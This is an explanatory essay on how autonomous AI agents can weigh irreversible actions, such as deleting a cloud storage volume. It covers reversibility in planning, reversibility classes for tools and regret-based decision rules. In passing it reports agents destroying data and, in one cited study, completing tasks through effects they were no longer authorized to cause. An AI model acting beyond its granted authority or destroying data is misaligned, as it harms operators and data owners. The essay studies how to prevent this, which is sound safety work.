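# Anticipated regret and irreversible actions by autonomous AI agents

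## The decision an agent faces before an irreversible action

An action is irreversible for an AI agent if the agent cannot restore what mattered in the earlier state with the authority and tools it has. Erasing the only copy of a database is a clear example. A compensable action is less serious because, although nobody can undo it exactly, someone can make up for its effects at a bounded cost, as a shop does when it refunds a mistaken charge.

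Before an irreversible action, an agent may have to decide what to do when it is probably right but could not repair the damage if it were wrong. Anticipated regret is one way to take that possible mistake into account before it happens. For each option, the agent estimates how far the result could fall short of the best it could have had, and it uses that estimate to choose. The idea comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty. Economists' related work on the value of keeping a choice open also bears on this problem, as do the training penalties that AI safety researchers have developed for agents that change more of the world than their task requires.

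### Permission and repair

"Agent" here means a language model that calls tools. Willison (2025), a software developer, reports the definition that Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic gave at a workshop: "models using tools in a loop". A tool is a function in an outside program, such as one that lists files or issues a refund. The model writes a call with the function's name and arguments, the surrounding software runs it, the result comes back as text, and the model writes its next call. The loop handles a call that erases a file the same way as a call that reads one. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *POLAR* that this makes the risk asymmetric once tools can write to live systems, because one irreversible mistake can cancel hours of correct work and later reasoning can't repair it. Recent data losses caused by agents support this point.

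Operators usually control an agent by granting or withholding permission to use particular tools, but permission to take an action doesn't determine whether the action can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. The right to delete something guarantees none of these. For example, an account can easily have the right to delete a disk but not the right to restore one from backup.

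For example, customers of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent virtual disks, known as EBS volumes, and software can delete one by sending a short command with the volume's identifier. According to AWS's *DeleteVolume*, the command's "dry run" setting only checks whether the caller has the required permissions, not what data would be lost. The command refuses to delete a volume that is still attached to a machine, which protects disks in current use but not a detached disk that holds the only copy of some data.

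Whether deleting an Amazon EBS volume can be undone depends on settings that someone else may have chosen months earlier. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* warns that the data is gone after deletion and suggests storing a snapshot (a saved copy) first. But *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced a way to keep deleted volumes for a set period if the customer has created a rule covering them, and *How does Recycle Bin work?* gives that period as one to seven days. The same command, sent with the same permission, can therefore be reversible in one account and irreversible in another. Even where a rule applies, the deletion becomes irreversible within a week if nobody notices the mistake.

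Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to tools, describes four hints that a tool's maker can declare, but none indicates whether anyone can reverse the tool's effect. The hints cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. They help software decide when to ask a person for confirmation. Sending an email destroys nothing but cannot be undone once the recipient has read it, while deleting a file from a folder with a version history is destructive and easy to reverse. The hints can also be false, since a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway.

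An undo command does not settle whether an action is reversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that undo should be described by its consequences, because reverting a local file does not retract a software release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that somebody has already copied.

An agent's permission can lapse between the check and the act. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents whose authority changed partway through a task. When the agents received no signal of the change, every model usually completed the task through an effect it was no longer authorized to cause. A GPT model with access to a status-checking tool used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. This result is encouraging, but checking authority doesn't stop an agent with current permission from making other mistakes, such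 as deleting the wrong disk.

### States, policies and values

Most methods for handling such choices use terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from rewards. The basic model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step, although the world may well change during that step.

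The theory adds up rewards over time, multiplying the reward one step ahead by a discount factor γ (gamma, a number between 0 and 1), the reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 today if γ = 0.99. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward.

The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy this equation:

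Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over possible next states. Irreversibility affects the last term. If an action destroys data, the next state no longer offers any course of action that needed the data, so the maximum is lower.

An agent with the right probabilities, the right rewards and a suitable discount factor would need no special rule for irreversible actions, because its Q-values would already account for their long-term consequences. The argument for such a rule is that real agents lack those inputs. For example, a reward that counts freed gigabytes but not lost customers gives the wrong Q-value for deleting data, and the agent may have no later chance to correct it.

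Agents also cannot see everything. *ProgAgent* (2026) models a tool-calling agent as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation at each turn, such as the text a tool returns, rather than the full state of the databases and files its calls may change. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) applies both the fully and the partially observable versions to language-model agents in general, with the model as the policy that training improves. An agent that cannot observe the full state has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in.

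### A volume that may hold live data

Suppose an operator gives an agent the routine task of freeing some storage, and the agent finds a detached volume that looks abandoned. With probability 0.995 nobody needs it, and with probability 0.005 it holds the only copy of live data. AWS advises customers who are clearing out unattached volumes to check the tags, which can record an owner or an application, and when each volume was last attached. These clues shift the probability, but a forgotten archive could also lack a tag or have been idle for a long time.

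The agent has four options. The payoffs below are invented, in arbitrary units, and the last column weights each payoff by its probability.

| Option | Volume unneeded (0.995) | Volume live (0.005) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete | 10 | −1,000 | 4.95 |
| Leave (the no-op) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive, then delete | 8 | −20 | 7.86 |
| Ask the owner | 7 | −3 | 6.95 |

The expected value of deleting is 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95 units. Making and keeping an archive copy subtracts 2 units, and if the data turns out to be live, the interruption and the work of restoring it subtract 20. Asking first subtracts 3 units for delay and attention in either case. The agent then does the right thing, so the result is 10 − 3 = 7 if the volume is unneeded and 0 − 3 = −3 if it is live.

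If the agent considers only deleting the volume or leaving it, deleting has the higher expected value, 4.95 against 0. An agent that deletes on this basis will destroy live data about once in every 200 such volumes. If it also considers making a copy or asking a question, deletion ranks third of the four options. The arithmetic is the same in both cases and only the options differ, so a good deal of practical safety depends on whether the agent thinks of the alternatives before it calculates.

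The ranking also depends on the probability of live data, which the agent can hardly know precisely. Deleting beats leaving the volume when that probability is below about 1%, and beats archiving it when the probability is below about 0.2%. The assumed 0.5% falls between the two, so an agent that underestimated the risk by a factor of three would delete the volume outright, because deletion would have the highest expected value under its estimate.

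Discounting can do similar harm. The table counts every payoff in full, as if γ were 1. Suppose instead that γ is 0.9 and the loss of live data enters the reward only when somebody misses the data, 30 steps later. The loss of 1,000 then counts as about 42, and the expected value of deletion rises to roughly 9.7, above the 7.96 that archiving can reach at most. The volume is the same, but the designer's choice of γ gives less weight to harm that surfaces late, as the loss of rarely used data tends to do.

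### Two meanings of regret

In everyday speech, regret is a feeling, and psychologists study how people make choices to avoid it. Regret also has two technical senses, which are differences between numbers and require no feeling. They are easy to confuse because both compare what an agent got with something better.

In the theory of choice, decision regret is the payoff of the best available option in the state that turns out to be true, minus the payoff of the option chosen. If the volume is live, the best option is to leave it, with a payoff of 0, so deleting it has a decision regret of 1,000. If the volume is unneeded, the best option is to delete it, with a payoff of 10, so leaving it has a decision regret of 10. The agent cannot observe these figures in advance, but it can estimate them for each state it considers possible. Anticipated regret is the decision regret that an agent estimates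 in this way and uses to choose its action.

Cumulative regret belongs to learning theory, and it scores a learner over a whole period against a reference policy. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states the usual form:

Regret(T) = T · g* − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

T is the number of steps, g* is the average reward per step of an optimal policy, and the sum in brackets is the reward the learner collected.

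The volume example shows how cumulative regret and decision regret differ. Suppose there are a thousand such volumes, and a reference policy that knows the odds and payoffs but, like the agent, cannot look inside a volume. The best it can do is archive every time, for an average payoff of 7.86. An agent that also archives every time has an expected cumulative regret of zero, but its decision regret is 2 on each unneeded volume, where deletion would have been better, and 20 on each live one. On average, an agent that deletes every volume falls short of the reference by 2.91 per volume, or 2,910 in total, and destroys five sets of live data. An agent that lost nothing irreplaceable but wasted 2.91 on every volume would have the same total.

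Another reason for care with cumulative regret is that learners normally discover which actions are bad by trying them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience, provably finds the right values, but Murphy notes that the proof requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. Other algorithms keep cumulative regret low by being optimistic. They overestimate the reward of actions they have seldom tried, and so try them. This is sensible for choosing which advertisement to show, but an agent that is optimistic about deleting the only copy of some data will learn that the action was bad only after the data is gone.

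Anticipated regret and minimax regret both use decision regret. Minimax regret is the rule that picks the option whose largest possible decision regret is smallest. Cumulative regret is used when an agent learns with the help of a mentor, a supervisor it can ask what to do, and the aim is to prove that asking keeps the total shortfall small. Option value calculations, side-effect penalties and approval gates don't need a concept of regret. Option value calculations use expected payoffs to value the freedom to decide later. Side-effect penalties compare states or attainable rewards, often against what would have followed from the no-op. An approval gate is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or refers a call before it runs.

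### The order of work

Someone building an agent for the storage task first has to determine whether the deletion is reversible, because the −1,000 in the table depends on it. If a retention rule covers the volume, the agent has the right to restore it, and the owner is likely to notice within the week, the true figure may be closer to the −20 for archiving. The options can be scored once this is settled. Based on the scores, it may be best for the agent not to commit yet, in which case it has to decide whether to wait for more information or ask somebody who has it.

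A designer needs those answers before shaping the training objective, because it is hard to reward good choices without knowing which ones they are. An approval gate comes after training, to catch the calls that a trained model still gets wrong. *When Agents Act Unwatched* ties the gate's strictness to the first step: the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it warrants before execution. Testing comes last and covers the model and the gate together. The test cases should include plenty of volumes that really are unneeded, because an agent that leaves every volume alone will pass any test that counts only lost data.

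## Working out whether an action can be undone

Setting the payoff for deleting a live volume at −1,000 assumes that nobody can recover the data. To check an assumption like this, an agent needs a definition of what counts as undoing an action and a way to find out whether the action can be undone. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from one state to another, have worked on both.

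### Reverse plans

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, use STRIPS, a simple planning language in which a state is the set of facts that are true. An action a has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, a list add(a) of facts it makes true, and a list del(a) of facts it makes false. Running a in state s removes the deleted facts and puts in the added ones:

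a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action a is reversible in a state s if some sequence of later actions, π, leads back to s, so that π[a[s]] = s. It is *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence, called its reverse plan, works in every state under consideration. If it is non-uniformly reversible, different starting states may need different sequences.

Suppose a disk is attached to machine A or machine B, and the action "detach" makes both "attached to A" and "attached to B" false. Reattaching the disk to its original machine undoes the action. Detaching therefore counts as reversible under the formal definition, which only requires that a suitable sequence exists, but it isn't uniformly reversible because the sequence depends on where the disk came from. The two cases look identical afterwards, so an agent that didn't record the original machine can't tell which sequence to use. If the action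 were "detach from A", attaching the disk to A would always undo it.

In *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) proved a general version of this point. If an action changes only variables that its precondition mentions, then a single reverse plan works in all states exactly when the plan also mentions only those variables. A plan that set another variable would leave it with the wrong value for some starting states, and a plan that required another variable to have a particular value couldn't run in states where that value was different. Their example is a truck on one-way roads. Driving from A to B can be reversed if the roads lead from B through C back to A. But if a truck can only enter an empty location, the plan fails whenever something is parked at C.

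To undo some actions, an agent has to observe the world before it can choose the next step. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues describe a satellite instrument that loses its calibration when it is switched back on. To undo "switch off", the satellite has to turn to a calibration target, recalibrate, and return to whichever direction it faced before. In one test, the planner took 261 seconds to find an undo plan with 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations.

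Undoing can also go wrong partway. Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, call an action weakly reversible if there is a chance of undoing all its effects, and strongly reversible if eventual success is guaranteed. Their example is airing a room by opening the door and window. Closing the window in a draught may break it, which makes the action only weakly reversible. If closing the door first makes it safe to close the window, the action is strongly reversible. Similarly, an agent's careless first attempt to recover data can destroy what a better attempt would have saved.

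In general, checking whether an action is reversible is as hard as planning. Tools make this harder because each one covers a family of possible calls. For example, "delete volume X" is a different action for each X. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, presented in July 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide reversibility for all such families if the conditions on the starting state can be arbitrary logical sentences. The strictest case, where one reverse plan has to work in every state, is easier because checking a single representative call is enough for the whole family.

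### An undo button for cloud operations

*Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) models 35 AWS operations as planning actions, including the volume deletion in the storage task. In the model, a volume must be available before it can be deleted, and it is deleted and unavailable afterwards unless the operation fails. No reverse plan existed because AWS offered no operation that made a deleted volume available again. The AWS Recycle Bin can now restore deleted volumes for accounts with a suitable retention rule.

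Weber and colleagues changed the action itself. Their system replaces a deletion with a "pseudo-delete" and performs the real deletion only when the user later gives a "commit" command. Abdelwahab, writing on the blog of the cloud host Railway, describes a similar design in a commercial service, where by default, deleting a volume schedules the deletion for later.

Operations that look like opposites may not reverse each other exactly. Restarting a stopped virtual machine, for example, may change its dynamic network address. Weber and colleagues therefore let the administrator list the properties that must be restorable, and the check ignores the rest. With pseudo-deletion added and a few properties left out, their software checked all 35 operations in 11 seconds by solving 1,330 planning problems. The result depends heavily on which properties the administrator lists. Leaving out a creation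 date is usually harmless, but if the network address is left out, the check may approve an "undo" that leaves other machines unable to find the server.

Daum and colleagues point out that this check examines only some of the possible starting states, so it could approve an operation that is irreversible in a state it skipped. It made no such error on the AWS operations, but it wrongly rejected some operations until someone added preconditions missing from the original descriptions. Daum and colleagues' method finds those preconditions automatically. It can also test whether the system can return to a state at least as good as the earlier one, which is often all an operator needs.

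### Learning what can be undone

A planner needs a written model of what each action does. Robotics researchers often lack one, so they have tried to learn reversibility from experience. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together. One attempts the task, while the other, the reset policy, earns reward for returning the robot to a normal starting state. Before the robot carries out an action a proposed by the task policy, the software checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. The action goes ahead only if

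Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where Q_min is a threshold that the designer chooses. Otherwise the reset policy takes over. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the Q-value is the probability that the return will succeed.

A "hard reset" is when someone has to restore the environment from outside. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training. For a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and also reached a higher reward. The method is less reliable in states the agent has never visited, because Q-values there can be badly wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several Q-functions and let the designer choose whether one low estimate is enough to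 stop an action or all of them must be low.

Other researchers looked for irreversibility in the order of events. In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues proposed a learned "arrow of time", a function trained to increase as an agent acts at random. A large increase marks a change that rarely reverses itself. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to predict which of two states comes first. If one state nearly always comes first, the change between them is probably hard to reverse, whereas a nearly random order means the agent evidently moves back and forth between them.

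According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the classifier learns from pairs of states within a limited time window. *Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies this window as a weakness because it excludes reversals that take longer. Another weakness is that the same cut-off is used to decide which actions to block in every situation, so the designer has to retune it for each environment.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) describes a problem that no choice of window would solve. If an object falls to the floor beyond a robot's reach, it stays there, and the states that follow are identical, so swapping their order changes nothing. The classifier therefore can't distinguish an object that is lost for good from one resting safely on the table.

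Shaik and Venkataraman also measured how often learning agents get trapped as recovery becomes harder. Their simulator can save a state, run a recovery attempt from it, and then restore it exactly. In a navigation task with an inescapable trap at its largest size, agents using the *Leave no Trace* method ended nearly every test run inside the trap. When the experimenters weakened only the trap's pull, so that agents could escape, none ended up stuck. The method's reset policy helped only where escape was possible, and it didn't reliably keep agents away from places where it wasn't.

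Small risks also add up over many actions. If each action has a probability ε of leading to an irreversible state, the chance of avoiding such states over n actions is (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that deletes 200 volumes, each with a 0.5% chance of holding live data, has about a 37% chance of losing no live data.

An agent using these methods learns what is irreversible partly by doing irreversible things. That is acceptable in a simulator, which the experimenter can restart, but not on a company's only copy of its customer records. An operator could let the agent practise on a test copy of the system, but what it learns would carry over only if the copy had the same backups, permissions and outside connections as the real one.

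### Declared classes for tool calls

The schemes that researchers published for tool-calling agents in 2026 depend less on trial and error. In most of them, someone declares in advance what recovery from each tool's effects would involve. (Kang and colleagues' POLAR instead searches for an inverse sequence at the time of the call.)

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

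- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as creating a file does.
- *Compensable* actions are those that a further action can make good, such as a booking that the agent can cancel for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

The first label can be misleading, because programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as with deleting a volume.

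Zhai and colleagues use the classes to analyse what happens when a user changes the instructions while the agent is working. Their irreversibility cost principle assigns a cost to each earlier action that conflicts with the new instructions. This cost is zero for an idempotent action and equals the cost of running the inverse for a reversible one. A compensable action has a cost that no algorithm can avoid, and after an irreversible action the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions.

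The principle follows directly from the definitions, so it isn't a new fact about agents. It is still useful in practice because it implies that better planning can't remove these costs once the agent has acted. A designer can reduce them only beforehand, by giving the agent tools that support compensation or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They argue that one minus this ratio is the minimum share of an agent's steps that will, on average, carry unavoidable costs. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine harmless tools and one that deletes volumes has a ratio of 0.9 whether it deletes a volume at every step or never.

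In the experiments, an agent that went back only to the earliest conflicting action did as well as one that restarted from scratch, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The tools were simulated, though, and came labeled with the correct class, so the experiments show what an agent can do with good labels but not where the labels would come from.

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme for labelling actions by reversibility has five classes, each with a suggested policy. It builds on their three requirements for exact restoration (a full record, authority and no outside exposure).

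| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state, with all three requirements met | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known step to an accepted equivalent, at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
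| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make good the effect | Never act autonomously |

A call takes the class of its least recoverable effect, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. An R3 action is irreversible for the agent because the agent can't repair it alone, even if an administrator could. An operator can lower some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but only if the software confirms before the call that the save succeeded. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure, because people will still know what they have read.

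The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent message as compensable, since the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi assign R4 to messages that deliver content to outsiders. A correction repairs most of the damage from a wrong meeting time, but not from a leaked password. A class based only on the tool will be wrong in one of these cases, so the classification also has to depend on the contents of the call.

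### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers, with AI assistance. The registry has 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and only 88 in the three classes between them. Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher (less recoverable) and 6 were lower. This check was not independent, because Sufi helped design the scheme and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

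The 51% match rate comes from a sample that deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, even though those classes are small. If each class counted in proportion to its size in the registry, the match rate would be about 74%, mainly because the review confirmed most of the read-only tools.

The results for R1 ("this can be restored") are more worrying because this label gives an agent the most freedom to make changes, allowing it to act without asking. The review confirmed only 1 of the registry's 31 R1 labels, moving 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Some of these changes reflect different assumptions about who might have seen an effect or who could repair it. Even so, the review changed a larger share of R1 labels than of any other.

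Using the hints that tool makers already supply would not solve the problem. Waghmare and Sufi translated the Model Context Protocol hints for 481 tools into their own classes, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118 of them. The hints gave a more cautious class for 85 tools and a less cautious one for 33. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry had hints marking them as read-only. The hints also can't express compensation, so every R2 tool in the comparison received the wrong class by the registry's standard. The registry's classes are draft judgments, so these figures measure disagreement and can't show which side is right.

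### When the undo destroys something else

Waghmare and Sufi also ran recovery procedures to see what they would restore. Their tests on text files show a danger that the planning definition doesn't cover. Suppose an agent saves a copy of a report and then makes a bad edit to the first paragraph. An hour later, a colleague adds a page of new work at the end. When somebody notices the bad edit, the agent restores its saved copy, which erases the colleague's page. The undo still counts as successful under the definition π[a[s]] = s, because the file is identical to the original.

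The agent erased a colleague's later edits in all eight trials in which it restored the whole snapshot after the colleague had changed the file. A more careful procedure restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. It kept the colleague's work every time, but left the agent's bad edit for someone else to fix. A third procedure tried to merge the two sets of changes. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's work in all four trials where the changes were in separate paragraphs, but made no change when they were on the same line.

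The definition fails here because classical planning assumes that only the plan's own actions change the world. In a shared system, the agent should aim for the state the world would have been in without its mistake, which may differ from the state it saved.

The same problem appeared in Git, a version-control system that records changes to code. Programmers usually undo a commit (a recorded change) by moving back one step in the history. This worked in an ordinary case, but after another contributor had added a commit, it removed that person's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The undo also failed to restore everything when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, because Git lost its record that a merge was in progress.

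In the database SQLite, an agent can usually undo the creation of a table by dropping it. But if someone has added a row since then, dropping the table destroys that row, even though the database looks as it did before the agent started. A ROLLBACK command did not undo updates to existing rows, because the tool had already made them permanent. Saving the old value and restoring it only if the row still held the agent's value worked much better. This reversed the agent's mistake even when someone had changed a different row, and it avoided overwriting any later change to the same row.

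Closing a browser tab can destroy an unsaved draft, but whether it does depends on the browser and the page, so a single label of "reversible" or "irreversible" doesn't fit every case. Reopening the tab brought back plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. If the page had saved every keystroke locally, the draft came back in every browser.

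Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims about recovery, and each involved only a few test files or databases, so the results can't establish how often undo fails in practice. The cases do show that a command can work exactly as documented and still lose somebody's work, so an operator should test a recovery procedure with a second person's changes in place before relying on it.

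### Classifying the volume options

The agent trying to free some storage has four options. For three of them, the right class from R0 to R4 depends on facts that the agent would have to check.

| Option | Class | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | R4, or R1 at best while a retention rule protects the volume | Does the rule cover this volume? May the agent restore it? Will anyone notice in time? |
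| Leave | R0 | Nothing further |
| Archive, then delete | R2 | Is the copy complete, readable and stored separately? May the agent restore it, and for how long? |
| Ask the owner | R0 inside the organization, R4 if the message discloses something to an outsider | Who will read the message, and what does it reveal? |

Archiving falls in R2 because a volume rebuilt from the copy has the same data but a new identifier. Any script that refers to the old identifier will need changing, which fits the bounded loss of 20 in the payoff table. The agent should restore the copy as a separate volume, in case somebody has since created a replacement and saved new work there.

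An action's class can't replace a measure of its harm. If the owner is an outside customer, even asking them about an old disk may count as R4, and the agent would need permission to send the question. Deleting the customer's only copy is also R4, though it would do much more harm. Waghmare and Sufi intend their classes to be used alongside an assessment of severity.

The checks can change which option has the highest expected value. Suppose a retention rule covers the volume, the agent can use it, and restoring live data from it costs 20, the same as restoring from an archive. If somebody is certain to notice the mistake in time, deleting is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 20 = 9.85, well above the 7.86 for archiving. Now let m be the probability that nobody notices before the retention period ends. The loss is then the full 1,000, and the expected value of deleting becomes

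9.85 − 4.9m

This falls below the value of archiving once m exceeds about 0.41. For rarely used data, m could easily be higher.

An archive copy can also fail. If the copy is unusable with probability q, and the loss is again 1,000, archiving is worth 7.86 − 4.9q. Asking the owner, which is worth 6.95, is better when q exceeds about 0.19. An agent that has never tried restoring one of its copies has little basis for assuming that q is lower.

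## Scoring options by anticipated regret

Once an agent knows whether it can undo an action, it can assign each option a payoff and compare the options by expected value or by anticipated regret. Under anticipated regret, a loss counts only to the extent that a different choice would have avoided it.

The table below gives the decision regret of all four options for the storage volume. The fourth column averages the two regrets, weighted by the same probabilities as before.

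| Option | Regret if unneeded (0.995) | Regret if live (0.005) | Expected regret | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete | 0 | 1,000 | 5.00 | 4.95 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 9.95 | 0 |
| Archive, then delete | 2 | 20 | 2.09 | 7.86 |
| Ask the owner | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 6.95 |

Expected regret ranks the options in the same order as expected value: archive, ask, delete, leave. The two rankings would match for any payoffs and probabilities.

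### Why expected regret changes nothing

Let u(a, s) be the payoff of option a in state s, and let M(s) be the best payoff that any option offers in that state. The decision regret of a is M(s) − u(a, s). Averaging over the states gives

E[regret of a] = E[M] − E[u(a)]

E[M] is what an agent would get on average if it always knew the state before choosing. Here it is 9.95, whichever option the agent picks. Every option's expected regret is therefore the same constant minus its expected value, so the option with the lowest expected regret has the highest expected value. The proof assumes that the action doesn't affect the probability of each state. This holds for the volume, whose data is either live or not before the agent acts.

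The result extends to people who care about regret as well as payoffs. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) defines such a person's utility as the payoff minus θ times the regret, where θ (theta) is the person's sensitivity to regret. The average utility of option a is then (1 + θ)E[u(a)] − θE[M]. A larger θ widens the gaps between options but never reorders them if the person's choice doesn't affect what they later learn about the world, though it often does.

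An agent that minimises expected regret makes the same choices as one that maximises expected value. To change those choices, a designer has to score each option by its largest possible regret instead of its average regret, or give large regrets more than their proportional weight.

### Minimising the largest regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the first approach in 1951. In symbols, his minimax regret rule is:

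choose a to minimise max over s of [ M(s) − u(a, s) ]

The largest regrets are 1,000 for deleting, 10 for leaving, 20 for archiving and 3 for asking, so the rule picks asking. The agent then ends up at most 3 units short of the best it could have done. A cruder cautious rule, which picks the option with the best worst-case payoff, would leave every volume alone because leaving can't lose anything. Minimax regret is less cautious because it also counts the 10 units the agent gives up by leaving an unneeded volume in place.

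Zeelenberg (1999), in *The use of crying over spilled milk*, notes that the rule is useful when the probabilities are unknown, since it doesn't need them. The volume example supports this, because asking has the highest expected value whenever the probability of live data is between about 5.6% and 70%. Asking is therefore a reasonable choice for an agent with little idea of the true probability.

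But the rule doesn't use good information about probabilities, as Zeelenberg also points out, so a very unlikely outcome can have too much influence. If the probability of live data is 0.5%, asking is 0.91 units worse per volume than archiving, or 910 units worse over a thousand volumes. Minimax regret also ranks leaving above archiving (a maximum regret of 10 against 20), although archiving is better in 995 cases out of 1,000.

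### Giving large regrets extra weight

In 1982 the economists David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, published versions of what became regret theory, which does use probabilities. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, state its basic form. Suppose option X pays x₁, …, xₙ in n possible states, option Y pays y₁, …, yₙ, and the states have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. A person chooses X over Y if

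p₁ψ(x₁, y₁) + … + pₙψ(xₙ, yₙ) > 0

The function ψ (psi) measures how the person feels about getting x when the other option would have given y. It is positive for elation and negative for regret, and ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x). The theory usually also assumes regret aversion, meaning that one large gap counts for more than two smaller gaps that add up to it. In symbols, ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) whenever x > y > z.

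If ψ is the difference x − y, comparing deletion with leaving gives 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95, which favours deletion. If ψ is the square of that difference with its original sign kept, the comparison gives 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 1,000,000 = −4,900.5, which strongly favours leaving.

For more than two options, Battigalli and colleagues describe a version by the economist John Quiggin that compares each payoff with the best one available in the same state, as the regret table does. An agent could then score each option by its average squared or cubed regret and choose the one with the lowest score.

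| Option | Average regret | Average squared regret | Average cubed regret | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete | 5.00 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave | 9.95 | 99.5 | 995 | 10 |
| Archive, then delete | 2.09 | 5.98 | 47.96 | 20 |
| Ask the owner | 3.00 | 9.00 | 27.00 | 3 |

Squaring the regrets moves deleting to last place but keeps archiving first. Cubing them moves asking ahead of archiving. As the exponent grows, the largest regret dominates the average and the ranking approaches that of minimax regret. An exponent of only 1.15 is enough to put leaving above deleting, and the theory doesn't specify which exponent a designer should use.

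The best argument for squaring regret is that it protects against bad probability estimates. An agent that minimises squared regret deletes the volume outright only if it puts the probability of live data below about 4 in a million, whereas an agent that maximises expected value does so below 0.2%.

This protection can lose far more value than it saves. When a volume is unneeded, archiving it scores 2 units lower than deleting it. If the true probability of live data were 4 in a million, the agent would give up about 500,000 units by making copies for each loss of 1,000 it prevented. A designer who thinks the agent deletes too readily should first check whether −1,000 understates the harm. Doubling the loss would make leaving a volume score higher than deleting it on expected value alone.

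### How unused options change the choice

The main objection to regret rules is that an option's score depends on which other options are available. Suppose the agent can only leave the volume or archive it. The best payoffs are now 8 if the volume is unneeded and 0 if it is live. The largest regret is 8 for leaving and 20 for archiving, so leaving is the minimax regret choice.

The agent could also have a reckless option, such as wiping every detached volume at once, which scores 40 if the data is unneeded and −5,000 if it is live.

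| Option | Largest regret without the reckless option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave | 8 | 40 |
| Archive, then delete | 20 | 32 |
| Reckless option | n/a | 5,000 |

The rule now picks archiving instead of leaving. It rejects the reckless option, but that option's payoff of 40 increases the regret of leaving. An agent that maximised expected value would take the reckless option here, since it is worth 14.8, but the switch to archiving doesn't depend on that. If the loss were 50,000, the reckless option would be worth about −210 and that agent would reject it too, but minimax regret would still switch to archiving.

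Squared regret has the same problem. With all four original options on the list, archiving scores 5.98 and asking scores 9.00, so the agent archives, because lower scores are better. If the operator forbids deletion without a copy, the best payoff for an unneeded volume falls from 10 to 8. Archiving now scores 2.00 and asking scores 1.04, so the agent asks. The ban changes the agent's choice even though the agent had ranked the banned option last.

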